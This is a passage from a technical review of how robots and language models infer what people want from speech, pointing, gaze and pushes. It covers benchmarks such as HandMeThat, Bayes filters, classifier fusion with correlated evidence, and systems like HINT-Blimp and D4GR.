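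On the FISER questions, GPT-5 succeeded on 81% of requests at level 1, 18% at level 2, 8% at level 3 and 7% at level 4. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a much smaller model, succeeded on 22% at level 1 and 4% at level 3. GPT-5's lead therefore shrank from 59 percentage points on the clear level 1 requests to 4 points on the more ambiguous level 3 requests.

Hosseynzadeh and colleagues also tried giving the models extra input with their own method, CEMIR. A language model writes a short description of the scene for each of the person's actions, and an image generator turns the description into a picture. CEMIR's results did not differ significantly from FISER's for any model at any level. For GPT-5 at level 2, the difference was 0.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.7 to 5.3).

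This is what we would expect from Bayes' rule. The pictures come entirely from the text, so they add no evidence about the goal. They could help only by making the existing evidence easier for the model to use, and there was no sign that they did. A photograph of a real room might help, because it could show something the text leaves out.

### How much the benchmark itself explains

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but no one seems to have published HandMeThat scores for newer ones. Its scores are also surprisingly low for its time. At level 2, it did half as well with the FISER questions as GPT-4 Turbo did two years earlier, and the gap was proportionally wider at levels 3 and 4. GPT-5 is the more capable model, so differences between the two tests probably explain much of the gap.

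One difference is that Hosseynzadeh and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes from all 25 goal templates, whereas the original level 2 episodes include many with relatively simple goals. They also counted a success only when the model identified the target object, while HandMeThat normally accepts any object that fits what the person has in mind. If a person would be happy with any of three apples and the dataset lists one as the target, a robot that understood the request perfectly could still fail two times in three.

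Fetching an object takes only four or five steps, so the seven-step limit leaves a robot enough time to bring one object but not a second if the first is wrong. Wan and colleagues imposed a similar limit because a robot could otherwise succeed by trying one object after another.

HandMeThat also lets the robot ask questions such as "Which type do you mean?", and the simulated person might answer that they want the apple or that any fruit will do. None of the systems scored above used this option. At level 4 in particular, a low score may be weak evidence of how well a robot can infer goals, because the sensible response would be to ask.

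The human scores help to separate the two explanations. People succeeded only 40% of the time at level 3 and 30% at level 4, so a large share of the failures there must come from the requests themselves. At level 2, people succeeded 80% of the time and GPT-5 only 18%. GPT-5 also failed on about a fifth of the level 1 requests, which required no inference. But even if the same share of level 2 requests failed for reasons other than inference, GPT-5 would have picked the right object in only about 22% of the rest. Weak inference therefore probably explains part of GPT-5's low score at level 2, though the stricter scoring makes it hard to tell how much.

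The human baseline is rough. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum collected 25 attempts at each level for the first version of HandMeThat. The second version must have used a different number, since 30% of 25 is not a whole number, and its round percentages suggest a small sample. If there were 10 attempts at each level, the 30% score would mean three successes.

Success at level 2 does not always require inferring a goal, either. The simple rule in the table picks an object that fits the request and is of the same kind as those the person has already handled. It scored 64% at level 2, up from 28% in the first version, probably because the earlier actions now make the next object more predictable. The rule has an advantage over the language models, since it works from an exact symbolic version of the request and the room. But it does not infer what the person is trying to achieve, and at levels 3 and 4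 it did as well as people.

The network with FISER did better than people at levels 3 and 4. It had learned from more than 100,000 episodes how often the simulated person has each goal and how they tend to phrase requests, which gave it a better prior and better likelihoods for this particular person. A household robot could benefit from learning its owner's habits in the same way, but the habits here are a program's. When a person was preparing soup, GPT-4 Turbo brought a radish because some soups contain radishes. The benchmark counted this as a mistake because none of its goals connect radishes with soup, though a real cook might have welcomed the radish.

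A newer benchmark, *WatchAct*, avoids some of these problems. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filmed real people moving objects on a table and paired each of 3,000 videos with an instruction. Of these instructions, 260 are ambiguous without the video. Four people who tried the benchmark planned correctly for 97% of the ambiguous instructions they saw, so nearly all of these have a determinate answer. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 43%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 20%.

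However, ambiguity may not be the main difficulty in WatchAct. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a correct plan only 30% of the time when it just had to copy what the person in the video had done. It may fail to follow the events in a video, or to turn them into a plan, before it has to infer what the person wants.

### When a prompted model matched people

Language models have done much better on a task with fewer possibilities. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) built an assistant called Tomcat that infers a person's intention entirely through prompted reasoning. They tested it on 20 problems in Doors, Keys & Gems, using 16 mazes adapted from the CLIPS study. Eight instructions were clear, six left out information the assistant needed, and six were ambiguous.

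Tomcat receives the maze as text, along with the person's movements and instruction. It then explains which gem the person seems to want and lists the steps that it and the person should take. Saad and colleagues ran it on three language models and compared it with 52 students, each of whom solved 10 of the problems. The table shows how often each identified the person's intention:

| | Two worked problems | Seven worked examples and extra rules |
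|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5% | 30% |
| People | 80% | – |

In the problem that people found hardest, the person walks toward a blue key and says, "Can you go get the red key?" There are two red keys, one of them locked behind a blue door. The person wants to open a blue door and a red door, so they plan to pick up the blue key themselves and need the assistant to bring the red key that is within reach. Only 56% of participants worked this out. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both answered correctly when given seven examples.

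These results are evidence against the idea that language models need Bayes' rule to interpret ambiguous requests. They also fit Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' prediction about giving language models a symbolic description of the maze. GPT-4o and people had similar accuracy, but the study was too small to show which was better. It had only 20 problems, so GPT-4o's 85% means 17 correct answers and people's 80% is equivalent to 16.

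The comparison also depends on how much help the model received. The students saw only two worked problems. When GPT-4o had the same information, it identified the intention half the time, significantly less often than the students did. Much of the method was in the prompt, since the seven examples show step by step how to get from a person's movements to the gem they want, and the extra rules require the model to infer the gem even when the instruction is unclear.

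Inference is easier in Tomcat's task than in HandMeThat. A maze has a handful of gems, and its walls and locked doors rule out many interpretations. In HandMeThat, dozens of objects may fit the words, and often several would help. The FISER study suggests that the extra objects make a large difference. When Wan and colleagues removed all the objects irrelevant to the person's goal, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded nearly 85% of the time, and its score fell sharply as they put the objects back.

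## Robots that combine speech, pointing and gaze to find an object

In 1980, Richard Bolt of MIT described "Put-that-there", a system that let a person sitting in front of a wall-sized screen move colored shapes by speaking and pointing. A sensor on the person's wrist tracked the direction of the arm, so the computer could carry out "Put that there" even though the words name neither the shape nor the place. A robot has the same problem when someone says, "Hand me that." It can treat this as simple goal inference, where each possible goal is for the person to have a particular object.

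### Updating the posterior while someone talks and points

Whitney, Eldon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting Multimodal Referring Expressions in Real Time*, gave a robot a Bayes filter, which applies Bayes' rule again and again as new observations arrive. The robot keeps a probability for each object x on a table and updates it 14 times a second:

new P(x) ∝ P(words | x) × P(left arm | x) × P(right arm | x) × old P(x)

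The likelihood of the words comes from a list of 16 words, each with a probability for each object. The list includes "bull" because the speech recognizer sometimes produced it when people said "bowl". When nobody is speaking, this likelihood is the same for every object, so it doesn't change their relative probabilities.

For pointing, the robot extends a line from the person's elbow through the wrist and measures the angle θ between that line and the direction of each object. The likelihood falls as the angle grows:

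P(arm | x) ∝ exp(−θ² / 2σ²)

The number σ sets how quickly it falls, and Whitney and colleagues use 1 radian, about 57 degrees. If the arm points far away from every object, as when someone scratches their nose, the robot ignores the gesture.

Before each update, the robot also moves a little probability from each object to the others, in case the person has started asking for something else. Its certainty therefore fades when no new evidence arrives. Whitney and colleagues aimed for a drop of about 10% a second.

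Suppose a table holds two similar cups and a bowl, all equally likely at first. A person says "cup" and points straight at the left cup. The right cup is 10 degrees from the line of the arm, and the bowl is 40 degrees from it. The word has an invented likelihood of 0.3 for each cup and 0.01 for the bowl. Leaving out the fading, the formula for pointing gives these results:

| Evidence | Left cup | Right cup | Bowl |
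|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| One instant of pointing alone | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| One second of pointing alone | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| The word and one second of pointing | 0.55 | 0.45 | less than 0.01 |
| The word and four seconds of pointing | 0.70 | 0.30 | less than 0.01 |

The word makes the bowl very unlikely but doesn't distinguish between the cups. A single instant of pointing favors the left cup over the right by only 1.5%, because 10 degrees is small compared with σ. The odds grow with every update, reaching 1.24 to 1 after one second and 2.3 to 1 after four. If the person adds a word such as "small" after one second, and that word is five times as probable for the left cup, the left cup's probability immediately rises to 0.86. When objects are close together, one descriptive word can distinguish them better than several seconds of pointing.

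Whitney and colleagues tested the filter on 13 people, who each took part in five trials. A laser pointer showed them which of four objects to ask for, and they asked in whatever way felt natural. The objects were about a foot apart. The table shows how often the most probable object was the right one:

| | Throughout the trial | At the end of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Speech only | 32% | 46% |
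| Pointing only | 73% | 80% |
| Both | 82% | 91% |

Speech did badly partly because many people said "Hand me that" and pointed to show which object they meant. The speech recognizer also lagged behind the camera. For one person who relied on speech and pointing equally, speech alone gave the right object 42% of the time, pointing alone 46%, and the two together 86%.

In 40 further trials, the robot handed over an object once the probability that the person wanted it passed 70%. It brought the right object after a single request in 65% of trials, failed to respond to the first request in 15%, and brought the wrong object in 20%. Many of the wrong choices seem to have happened because the body-tracking software placed the person's skeleton slightly too high, so the line of the arm passed closer to the object behind the one the person wanted.

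The filter has no protection against this kind of error. If the tracker shifts the line by 10 degrees in the example with the cups, the robot gives the wrong cup a probability of 0.70 after four seconds, and further pointing raises that probability. The formula treats the 56 updates as separate pieces of evidence, although they all contain the same mistake.

Whitney and colleagues also added information about how people use objects to the filter. They counted how often one ingredient follows another in 42,212 recipes and used the counts to predict the next request in a simulated kitchen with 70 ingredients. After coconut milk, for example, soy sauce is more likely than garlic. When the only other evidence was a simulated gesture toward a group of three ingredients, knowing the previous ingredient raised accuracy from 23% to 43%. When there was also an ambiguous spoken request, it raised accuracy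 only from 74% to 78%, since there was less uncertainty to remove.

### How accurately people point

*LEGS-POMDP* (He, Tellex and Liu, 2026) measured pointing errors in 4,221 examples of people referring to objects with words and gestures. On average, the line from elbow to wrist, which Whitney and colleagues used, missed the object by 20 degrees, the line from eye to wrist by 24, and the line from shoulder to wrist by 17. Averaging the lines from the eye, shoulder and elbow reduced the error to 14 degrees, which is still more than the 10 degrees between the two cups.

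He and colleagues built a robot that has to search for the object as well as identify it. They model the task as a POMDP in which the object's location is hidden. The robot multiplies likelihoods for what it sees, what the person says and where the person points, then plans where to move and look. In simulated grids of up to 20 by 20 squares, it found the right object 48% of the time without instruction, 62% with pointing, 71% with speech and 89% with both.

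These instructions were simulated too, so the scores don't show how well the robot would understand real people. He and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot with an arm, but they describe those tests as a qualitative demonstration.

### Combining separate classifiers

The likelihood of some kinds of evidence, such as the objects someone has already put in front of them, is hard to write down. An alternative is to train a classifier, a program that takes one kind of evidence and directly outputs a probability for each goal. In *Multimodal Uncertainty Reduction for Intention Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, Trick, Koert and colleagues (2019) trained four classifiers for a robot arm that helps a seated person prepare food, one each for the person's speech, the end point of a reaching gesture, the direction of gaze and the objects on the work surface. A cutting board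 and knife, for instance, suggest that the person wants a bread roll.

To combine the four outputs, Trick and colleagues multiply them and rescale the result, a method called the independent opinion pool:

P(g | x₁, …, x₄) ∝ P(g | x₁) × … × P(g | x₄)

Here g is a goal and x₁ to x₄ are the four kinds of evidence. The formula multiplies posteriors, whereas the Bayes filter multiplies likelihoods. Each posterior already contains the prior, so the product contains it four times. The repetition doesn't affect the result if all the goals are equally likely at first, as Trick and colleagues assume, because the prior then cancels out.

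When priors are unequal, multiplying the classifiers' outputs exaggerates the probability of the likelier goal because it counts the prior more than once. Suppose a person wants tea 80% of the time and coffee 20% of the time, and two classifiers have no useful evidence. Each should output 0.8 for tea and 0.2 for coffee. Multiplying the outputs gives 0.64 for tea and 0.04 for coffee, and normalizing gives tea a probability of 0.94 when it should still be 0.8. Dividing the product by the extra copies of the prior before normalizing corrects this.

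Trick and colleagues tested the pool on 90 recorded requests from one person. The nine possible goals were eight objects and help with standing up. They deliberately chose goals that were easy to confuse by sound or position.

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gaze | 59% |
| Speech | 63% |
| Objects on the work surface | 79% |
| Gesture | 86% |
| All four | 94% |

Adding speech to the other three slightly reduced accuracy, but using all four left the least uncertainty on average. The remaining uncertainty was often warranted. For example, the classifiers repeatedly confused the tomato and the roll, and their conflicting outputs gave an uncertain result for those two. This is good evidence that even weak classifiers can help, but the data came from one person, so it is unclear whether the system would work for someone who reaches or looks around differently.

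### Why correlated evidence produces false confidence

Multiplying the probabilities from different sources is correct only if the sources' errors are independent. Trick and Rothkopf (2021), in *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation*, consider two classifiers that both give probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to three possible answers. Multiplying gives 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04, which makes the first answer 82% likely. But if the second classifier always copies the first, the right probability is still 60%, because the second output adds no information. Multiplying four identical outputs would raise the figure to 98%.

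As with words and actions, agreement between cues is a problem only when they share errors. One badly placed camera can distort the estimates of both gaze and gesture, while a noisy room may cause speech recognition errors without affecting the camera.

Trick and Rothkopf correct for this by learning from examples with known answers. Their model estimates what each classifier tends to output for each true answer, and treats the outputs of two classifiers as partly separate and partly shared. The larger the shared part, the higher the correlation, and the less the classifiers' agreement should increase certainty. If the correlation is perfect, combining them removes no uncertainty.

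The simulations used log-loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes; lower scores are better. The proposed method scored 0.83 when the two classifiers were independent and 0.94 when they were perfectly correlated, which was no better than using one classifier. When the correlation was high, methods that assumed independence did worse than a single classifier. A second test used the odds that pairs of bookmakers gave for football matches. These odds were almost perfectly correlated, so, as expected, combining them did not reduce the uncertainty.

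These tests did not involve robots. Using the correction on a robot would require recordings of many requests in which every kind of evidence is present and the true goal is known. Most of the robot systems described here simply multiply the evidence together or let a language model combine it.

*Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) shows how the problem can arise. The robot in this study multiplies three probabilities for each object it knows about. The first depends on how well the object fits the spoken description, the second on which Japanese word for "this" or "that" the speaker uses, and the third on the direction of pointing. Japanese has separate words for things near the speaker, near the listener and far from both.

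Both the second and the third probability can depend on the wrist position estimated from the camera image. If someone says the word for things near the speaker, the robot looks for objects around the speaker's wrist. It also uses the wrist position to work out the direction of pointing. An error in this position may therefore shift both probabilities toward the same wrong object.

Treating speech and pointing as independent can also waste information. He et al. acknowledge that their formula ignores the connection between pointing and words such as "that". In the experiment by Whitney et al., people tended either to describe the object clearly or to say something like "hand me that thing". Someone who says only "that" is relying on the gesture and may well point more carefully, so the robot should give the gesture more weight. A formula that treats the two separately cannot make this adjustment.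 Some systems give each source its own weight, and *Learning Multimodal Confidence for Intention Recognition* (2024) describes a way to learn how much confidence to place in each.

### How gaze differs from pointing

People usually point to show something to someone, but they mostly look at things without meaning to communicate. *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2025) describes gaze as passive and notes that words tend to convey what a person wants while gaze conveys where it is. A robot can therefore learn from gaze without extra effort from the person. But people also look at objects that are bright or in the way, and at ones they are about to reject.

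Jeon and colleagues' formula for the likelihood treats a gesture or an instruction as a choice among options, where better options are more probable. A glance is often not a choice in this sense, so a better model would estimate how often someone who wants the cup looks at the cup, the bowl or the robot's face. Some of the probabilities for looking at unwanted objects would be fairly high.

People often look at an object before they name it or point to it, so the useful glance may be over by the time a robot hears "this". In Whitney and colleagues' filter, pointing at an object for longer always makes that object more probable. *Exploring Temporal Dependencies in Multimodal Referring Expressions with Mixed Reality* (2019) proposes that a filter should also use the timing of head movements and gestures relative to speech, so that it can ignore those unrelated to the request.

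*GazeSplat* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the timing of a person's words and gaze to identify the object they mean. The robot has a three-dimensional map of the rooms, with a permanent label for each object. The person wears an eye tracker, and a speech recognizer records when they say each word. When the person says "Bring me this cup", the robot considers what they looked at from 2 seconds before the word "this" to 0.6 seconds after it. An object qualifies if it is a cup and the person looked at it for at least 0.3 seconds. If several objects qualify, the robot picks the one the person was looking at closest in time to the word "this". Looks longer than 0.3 seconds get no extra weight.

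The eye tracker is accurate to about 1 degree, so it could easily separate two cups 10 degrees apart. For smaller angles, Liu and colleagues consider a narrow cone of directions around the measured gaze. Each direction adds to the score of the object it hits, and directions near the center add more. The robot then adjusts for large objects getting higher scores because of their size. If no object has a clear enough lead, the robot does not choose one.

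Six people provided recordings with identical tennis balls, identical cups and other objects. The table shows accuracy for people standing still, depending on the angle between the target and its nearest neighbor:

| Angle | Cone of directions | Single line of gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 degree | 65% | 8% |
| 1 to 2.5 degrees | 89% | 28% |
| 2.5 degrees or more | 95% | 58% |

In most of the single line's failures, it missed every object. BayesGaze, an earlier method that builds a posterior from successive gaze measurements, was right in 81% of these trials overall, compared with 85% for the cone. It was designed for flat targets, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether voting is better than Bayes' rule in general.

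A four-legged robot then received 24 requests that combined gaze and speech. It completed 22, including 15 of the 16 that began with the robot outside the room. In both failures, it chose the wrong object or none. It delivered every object it had identified correctly.

However, in the accuracy tests, participants followed instructions on cards to look at particular objects. The results show that the system can identify where someone is looking, which is easier than inferring what they want from a mixture of useful and stray glances. The map also has to be made in advance and does not update when someone moves an object.

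*HEIR*, a dataset by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), provides more natural evidence. Seventeen people made 1,836 requests in their own words during staged household activities, while a human operator controlled the robot.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how well Gemma 4, an open model from Google, could work out what each person wanted:

| Information given to the model | Correct locations | Correct plans |
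|---|---|---|
| Words only | 20% | 30% |
| Robot's view | 55% | 64% |
| Person's and robot's views | 71% | 72% |
| Both views, assuming the person looks at the center of theirs | 71% | 75% |
| Both views and measured gaze | 78% | 78% |

Much of the improvement came from a camera on the person's head, which shows roughly what they are facing. Tracking their eyes added about 6 percentage points for locations and 3 for plans. Gaze therefore helps with realistic requests, but much less than tests with identical objects might suggest.

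### Giving gaze and speech to a language model

*SemanticScanpath* (Menendez, Gienger and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead of computing a posterior. Its software turns a person's gaze into a written list of the objects they looked at, in order, with the seconds spent on each. An early 2024 version of GPT-4 receives this list along with the person's words. It can look up which objects are on the table, and then names the ones the person needs. The prompt includes the advice that people usually look at an object before mentioning it and that stray glances tend to be short.

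Seven coworkers of the researchers each made six requests, three at a breakfast table and three at a table with drinks. Each table held five objects.

| Request | Intended object | Accuracy without gaze | Accuracy with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you help me with this?" | Cereal box and bowl | 0% | 92% |
| "Could you pass me that bottle?" | Milk | 78% | 100% |
| "Can I also have some sugar?" | Small bowl | 0% | 56% |
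| "I'm thirsty, can I have a drink?" | Cola, not Cola Zero | 9% | 86% |
| "Could you use this glass?" | Red glass | 18% | 100% |
| "I'd like to have some ice cubes with it." | Bowl | 5% | 77% |

Without gaze, the model did well only on the bottle, probably because the person had just mentioned cereal. The sugar and ice were hard even with gaze, because the robot could not see what was in the bowls and had to infer it from where the person looked.

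Averaged over the six requests, the model's accuracy was 85% when it used gaze. Accuracy fell to 72% when Menendez and colleagues removed the duration of each glance, but only to 84% when they shuffled the order. The model was wrong more often when people had spent longer looking at objects they didn't want, though it was sometimes right even then.

The experiment made gaze more like pointing than it usually is. The system measured the direction of the head rather than the eyes, and participants practiced by aiming their noses at objects. They were also told to look at the relevant objects as they spoke, and had to repeat a request if the system had not registered the target. They were free to look at other things too, but the results probably overstate how well the system would work with someone who was not trying to help it.

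There is also less data than it seems, because Menendez and colleagues made the 343 conversations for each table by mixing recordings of seven people. The 86% accuracy for the drink is almost exactly six out of seven, which is what we would see if the model failed every time on one person's recording. Treating the 343 conversations as separate tests creates false confidence for the same reason that treating copied classifiers as independent does.

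### What is lost without an explicit posterior

A language model can use knowledge that would be hard to put into a hand-built likelihood. For example, it can connect a request for sugar with an unlabeled bowl without training on the task. Whitney and colleagues' list of 16 words would include that connection only if someone had added it.

But the robot no longer has a probability for each object, so it has no clear threshold for acting. Whitney and colleagues could make their robot more cautious by raising the threshold from 70% to 90%. Menendez and colleagues' prompt tells the model to ask for clarification if it is not sure, without defining how sure it has to be. For "Can you help me with this?", the robot asked a question in almost every reply, although it had chosen the right objects about 71% of the time across all versions of the system. Some of these questions were reasonable because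 the request also left the action unclear. Still, a designer cannot easily tell whether the model asks because it is uncertain or because it tends to produce polite replies. An explicit posterior would also let the robot weigh the downside of asking a question against the downside of making a mistake, as REVOIR does.

It is also harder to find out why a robot chose an object when it uses GPT-4 instead of a Bayes filter. In a Bayes filter, one can remove the factor for pointing and see how the result changes. GPT-4 gave reasons for its choices, such as that a person had looked longer at the cola than at the Cola Zero, but Menendez and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. It is also unclear whether the model counts related clues twice, so one cannot apply Trick and Rothkopf's correction.

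The robot may also respond more slowly, because SemanticScanpath waits for the end of the request, whereas Whitney and colleagues' filter could settle on an object before the person had finished speaking. *Gaze2Act* (2026) goes further in replacing separate steps with a trained network. In the robot's camera image, it marks the object the person is looking at, and the network turns the image and instruction into movements. This lets a person redirect a humanoid robot partway through a task, but the mark does not show how likely it is that the person means a different object.

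Oyama and colleagues use a language model alongside explicit probabilities. They multiply their three probabilities, then give GPT-4o the five most likely objects and their probabilities. GPT-4o either picks one or asks a single question. In a real room, the full system did about 1.3 times as well as versions that could neither ask questions nor locate the person by sound. When the person was initially out of view, it did about twice as well. The comparison removed both abilities together, so it does not measure how much the questions contributed.

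He and colleagues keep the posterior throughout. On their real robot, GPT-4o identifies which object in the camera image fits the description, and its answer is one of several sources of evidence used to update the posterior. In a separate test, GPT-4o chose the right object 91% of the time, compared with 62% for a conventional object detector.

The robot uses its posterior to decide whether to keep searching. In simulations without any instruction, a robot that planned ahead using its posterior succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 63% for one that chose the first object it saw. This advantage depended on an accurate posterior. When the planning robot represented its uncertainty with a limited number of random samples instead of a probability for every location, its success rate fell to 45%.

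## Robots that combine a person's physical actions with speech

People can also show a robot what they want by pushing it or by doing a task while it watches. HINT-Blimp, a system from September 2026, combines pushes with spoken directions to send a floating robot to one of several places. *Improved Inference of Human Intent by Combining Plan Recognition and Language Feedback* (Idrees, Yun and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system, D4GR, which follows the steps of a household task and can ask the person about them. People speak to D4GR only to answer its questions.

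### Why a push is evidence

Many robots treat a push as a disturbance. They give way while someone pushes them, then return to their original path. If such a robot is carrying coffee too high above a table, the person has to keep pushing it down.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong. Their robot therefore uses the push as evidence about what the person wants, and changes how it carries out the rest of the task. In their user studies, participants preferred robots that learned this way. But pushes are imprecise, and someone who lowers the robot's arm may accidentally tilt a cup it is holding. To reduce this problem, the robot learns only about the aspect of the task that the person most likely meant to correct.

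### A destination and a way of getting there

The robot in HINT-Blimp is a small quadcopter attached to a helium balloon, so people can safely push it by hand. Cameras track its position. The robot is given the possible destinations, but only the person knows where the obstacles are.

Each of HINT-Blimp's hypotheses about what the person wants contains a destination and a way of moving toward it. A linear dynamical system combines the two:

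velocity = A(x − x\*)

Here x is the robot's position, x\* is the destination, and the matrix A determines how quickly the robot closes the distance in each direction. Every candidate A eventually brings the robot to x\*.

Suppose the robot is 4 meters east and 4 meters north of a destination. If A shrinks both distances at the same proportional rate, the robot flies in a straight line. If A shrinks the northern distance at twice the proportional rate of the eastern one, the robot is 1 meter north of the destination when it is 2 meters east, so its path curves.

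### Reweighting the hypotheses

Because infinitely many paths are possible, HINT-Blimp uses a particle filter, which represents the posterior with a limited number of sample hypotheses called particles. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) also used a particle filter, in which each particle contained a goal and part of a plan for reaching it.

When the person pushes or speaks, the filter multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood of that cue. It then draws a new set of particles at random in proportion to the weights, which copies hypotheses that explain the cue well and tends to remove the others. The robot heads for the destination whose particles have the largest total weight, following the path of the best particle among them.

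Because a particle never changes its destination, the robot could never recover if a misleading push eliminated every particle for the true destination. The filter therefore always keeps a few particles for each destination.

The likelihood of a push under a hypothesis depends on how well the hypothesis predicts the robot's motion in the five seconds after the push begins. In the example above, the straight path requires the robot to move west and south at equal speeds, while the curved path requires it to move south twice as fast as west. A push to the southwest therefore favors the straight path, and a more southerly push favors the curved one. Hypotheses with different destinations also predict different motions, so a push gives evidence about both the destination and the path.

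The likelihood of a spoken direction depends only on the angle between that direction and the destination. A particle, or hypothesis, gets the largest boost if its destination lies exactly in the direction the person named. The boost falls along a bell curve as the angle grows, but never reaches zero. The word "right" therefore has the same effect on every hypothesis with the same destination, whatever its path.

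Speech can still affect the path indirectly. In one demonstration with three destinations, an obstacle blocked the straight route to Goal 2. The person pushed the robot toward Goal 1, then said "go right". With invented likelihoods, the probabilities might change like this:

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any cue | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of the push | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
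| After the push | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of "right" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| After "right" | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

The push favored Goal 1, but it also favored paths to Goal 2 that started toward Goal 1. Those paths remained when the spoken direction made Goal 2 the most likely destination, so the robot curved around an obstacle it had no information about.

### A fixed budget for each push

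A tracking system can record hundreds of positions and velocities during one push. If the person's aim is 10 degrees off, nearly all of these measurements will be off by a similar amount, so treating them as independent would make the inference overconfident, as in Whitney and colleagues' pointing filter.

HINT-Blimp avoids this by giving each push a fixed total amount of evidence, divided among its measurements. Dividing it evenly is equivalent to raising each measurement's likelihood to an exponent, called an evidence weight, that gets smaller as the number of measurements grows.

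Suppose each measurement is twice as probable if the person wants destination A as if they want B. Without a budget, 10 measurements would favor A by about 1,000 to 1, and 500 measurements would favor it by a 151-digit number to 1. If the budget is three measurements, the exponent is 3/10 for 10 measurements and 3/500 for 500, and the odds are 8 to 1 in both cases. A spoken direction doesn't need a budget because the filter uses it only once.

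Even with the budget, a person's pushes can depend on each other. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, describe a person guiding two robot arms that are carrying a bag of groceries. The person can move only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm away from an obstacle brings it closer to the other and squeezes the bag, so the person has to adjust the other arm too. A robot that interprets the pushes separately may conclude that the person wants the bag squeezed. Li and colleagues' method evaluates the whole sequence together. Participants in their experiments conveyed what they wanted better with this method than when the robot treated each push separately or considered only the final path.

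### How well the blimp found the destination

Five people each completed 60 trials with eight possible destinations, 300 trials in total. They could only push in 100 trials, only speak in another 100, and do both in the remaining 100. A trial succeeded if the robot reached the right destination after at most five pushes or spoken directions.

People succeeded in 86% of trials when they could both speak and push, usually after two interactions, and in 63% when they could only speak. Pushing alone failed less often than speech alone, and nearly half of its successes took a single push. But when a push was ambiguous, the person had to walk over to the robot to correct it.

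All five participants said they pushed first to set a rough direction, then used speech to choose among the remaining destinations. Four of them preferred having both options. The central destinations were the hardest to indicate because they were close to others.

Five interactions is a generous limit. A robot that tried a different destination at random after each cue would find the right one within five attempts 62.5% of the time, about the success rate for speech alone. It would succeed within two attempts only 25% of the time, so the combined method's speed is better evidence that the inference works than its 86% success rate.

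HINT-Blimp's designers also tested the effect of the prior in a simulation, with 40 trials for each prior. The robot needed an average of 1.75 interactions when all eight destinations were equally likely at the start. It needed 1.88 when the prior gave 40% of the probability to the destination farthest from the true one, and 1.45 when it gave 40% to the true one. A single cue could therefore usually overcome a bad prior. But the farthest destination is probably among the easiest to rule out, since it often lies in a very different direction. A prior that favored a close neighbor of the true destination would have been a harder test.

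HINT-Blimp updates its probabilities only when the person pushes or speaks, so they don't change when someone lets it carry on. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) examines whether when people intervene is also informative. The study used recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm that put shapes into holes. The participants could grab the arm at any time to correct it.

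Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict when people would intervene for each possible goal, then combined its predictions with where people grabbed the robot's arm and how they first moved it. Using the timing made the inferred goals more accurate when the data left out corrections from the last 10% of the robot's motion, but worsened the results when those corrections were included. It also didn't help once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually released it very close to the goal.

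### Watching a task and asking about it

Idrees and colleagues designed D4GR, short for Dialogue for Goal Recognition, to help people who lose track of everyday tasks, such as people with dementia. In their example, someone making coffee stops to wash their hands, then turns the faucet on and off without using soap. The robot asks about this step, then suggests using the soap.

D4GR uses a hierarchical task network, a tree that divides each goal into smaller tasks and finally into single actions. The robot looks for sequences of actions in the tree that would explain what its sensors have detected. The probability of a goal is the total probability of the explanations that lead to it. People can switch between goals or make mistakes.

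At each step, the robot can wait or ask, "I believe that you just did action X, is this correct?", where X is the action it considers most likely. It assumes that people answer correctly 99% of the time. Suppose the sensors suggest a 60% probability that the person turned off the faucet and a 40% probability that they used soap. If the robot asks about the faucet, a "yes" raises the faucet probability to over 99% and a "no" lowers it to about 1.5%. The new probabilities then change how likely the robot considers each goal. After a "no", the robot also tells the person what it thinks they should do next.

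A question earns the robot 5 points if the person has made a mistake and the robot names the action they actually took. Any other question loses it 5 points. If the robot considered only the current step, it would therefore ask whenever it estimated its chance of earning the points at more than 50%.

D4GR also models the problem as a POMDP and simulates possible future steps and answers before deciding. It can therefore anticipate what it would learn from a question, unlike CLIPS, whose QMDP rule assumes that the goal will become known anyway.

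### Results against watching and always asking

Idrees and colleagues ran 880 trials with simulated people. In a kitchen, the goals were to wash hands, make tea and make coffee. In another environment, the goals were to spell five words with blocks. The sensors were right between 80% and 99% of the time.

With the least reliable sensors, D4GR identified the goal about 1 percentage point more accurately than a system that only watched. It predicted the person's next action about 4 points more accurately in the kitchen and 2 points more accurately with the blocks. A system that asked a question at every step did better than D4GR, by 3 points for goals and 7 for actions, but D4GR asked 68% fewer questions. The table shows the costs in the kitchen with the least reliable sensors:

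| | Only watches | D4GR | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with a question | 0% | 31% | 100% |
| Computing time per step | 0.4 seconds | 13.9 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Total points | – | −24.5 | −41.8 |

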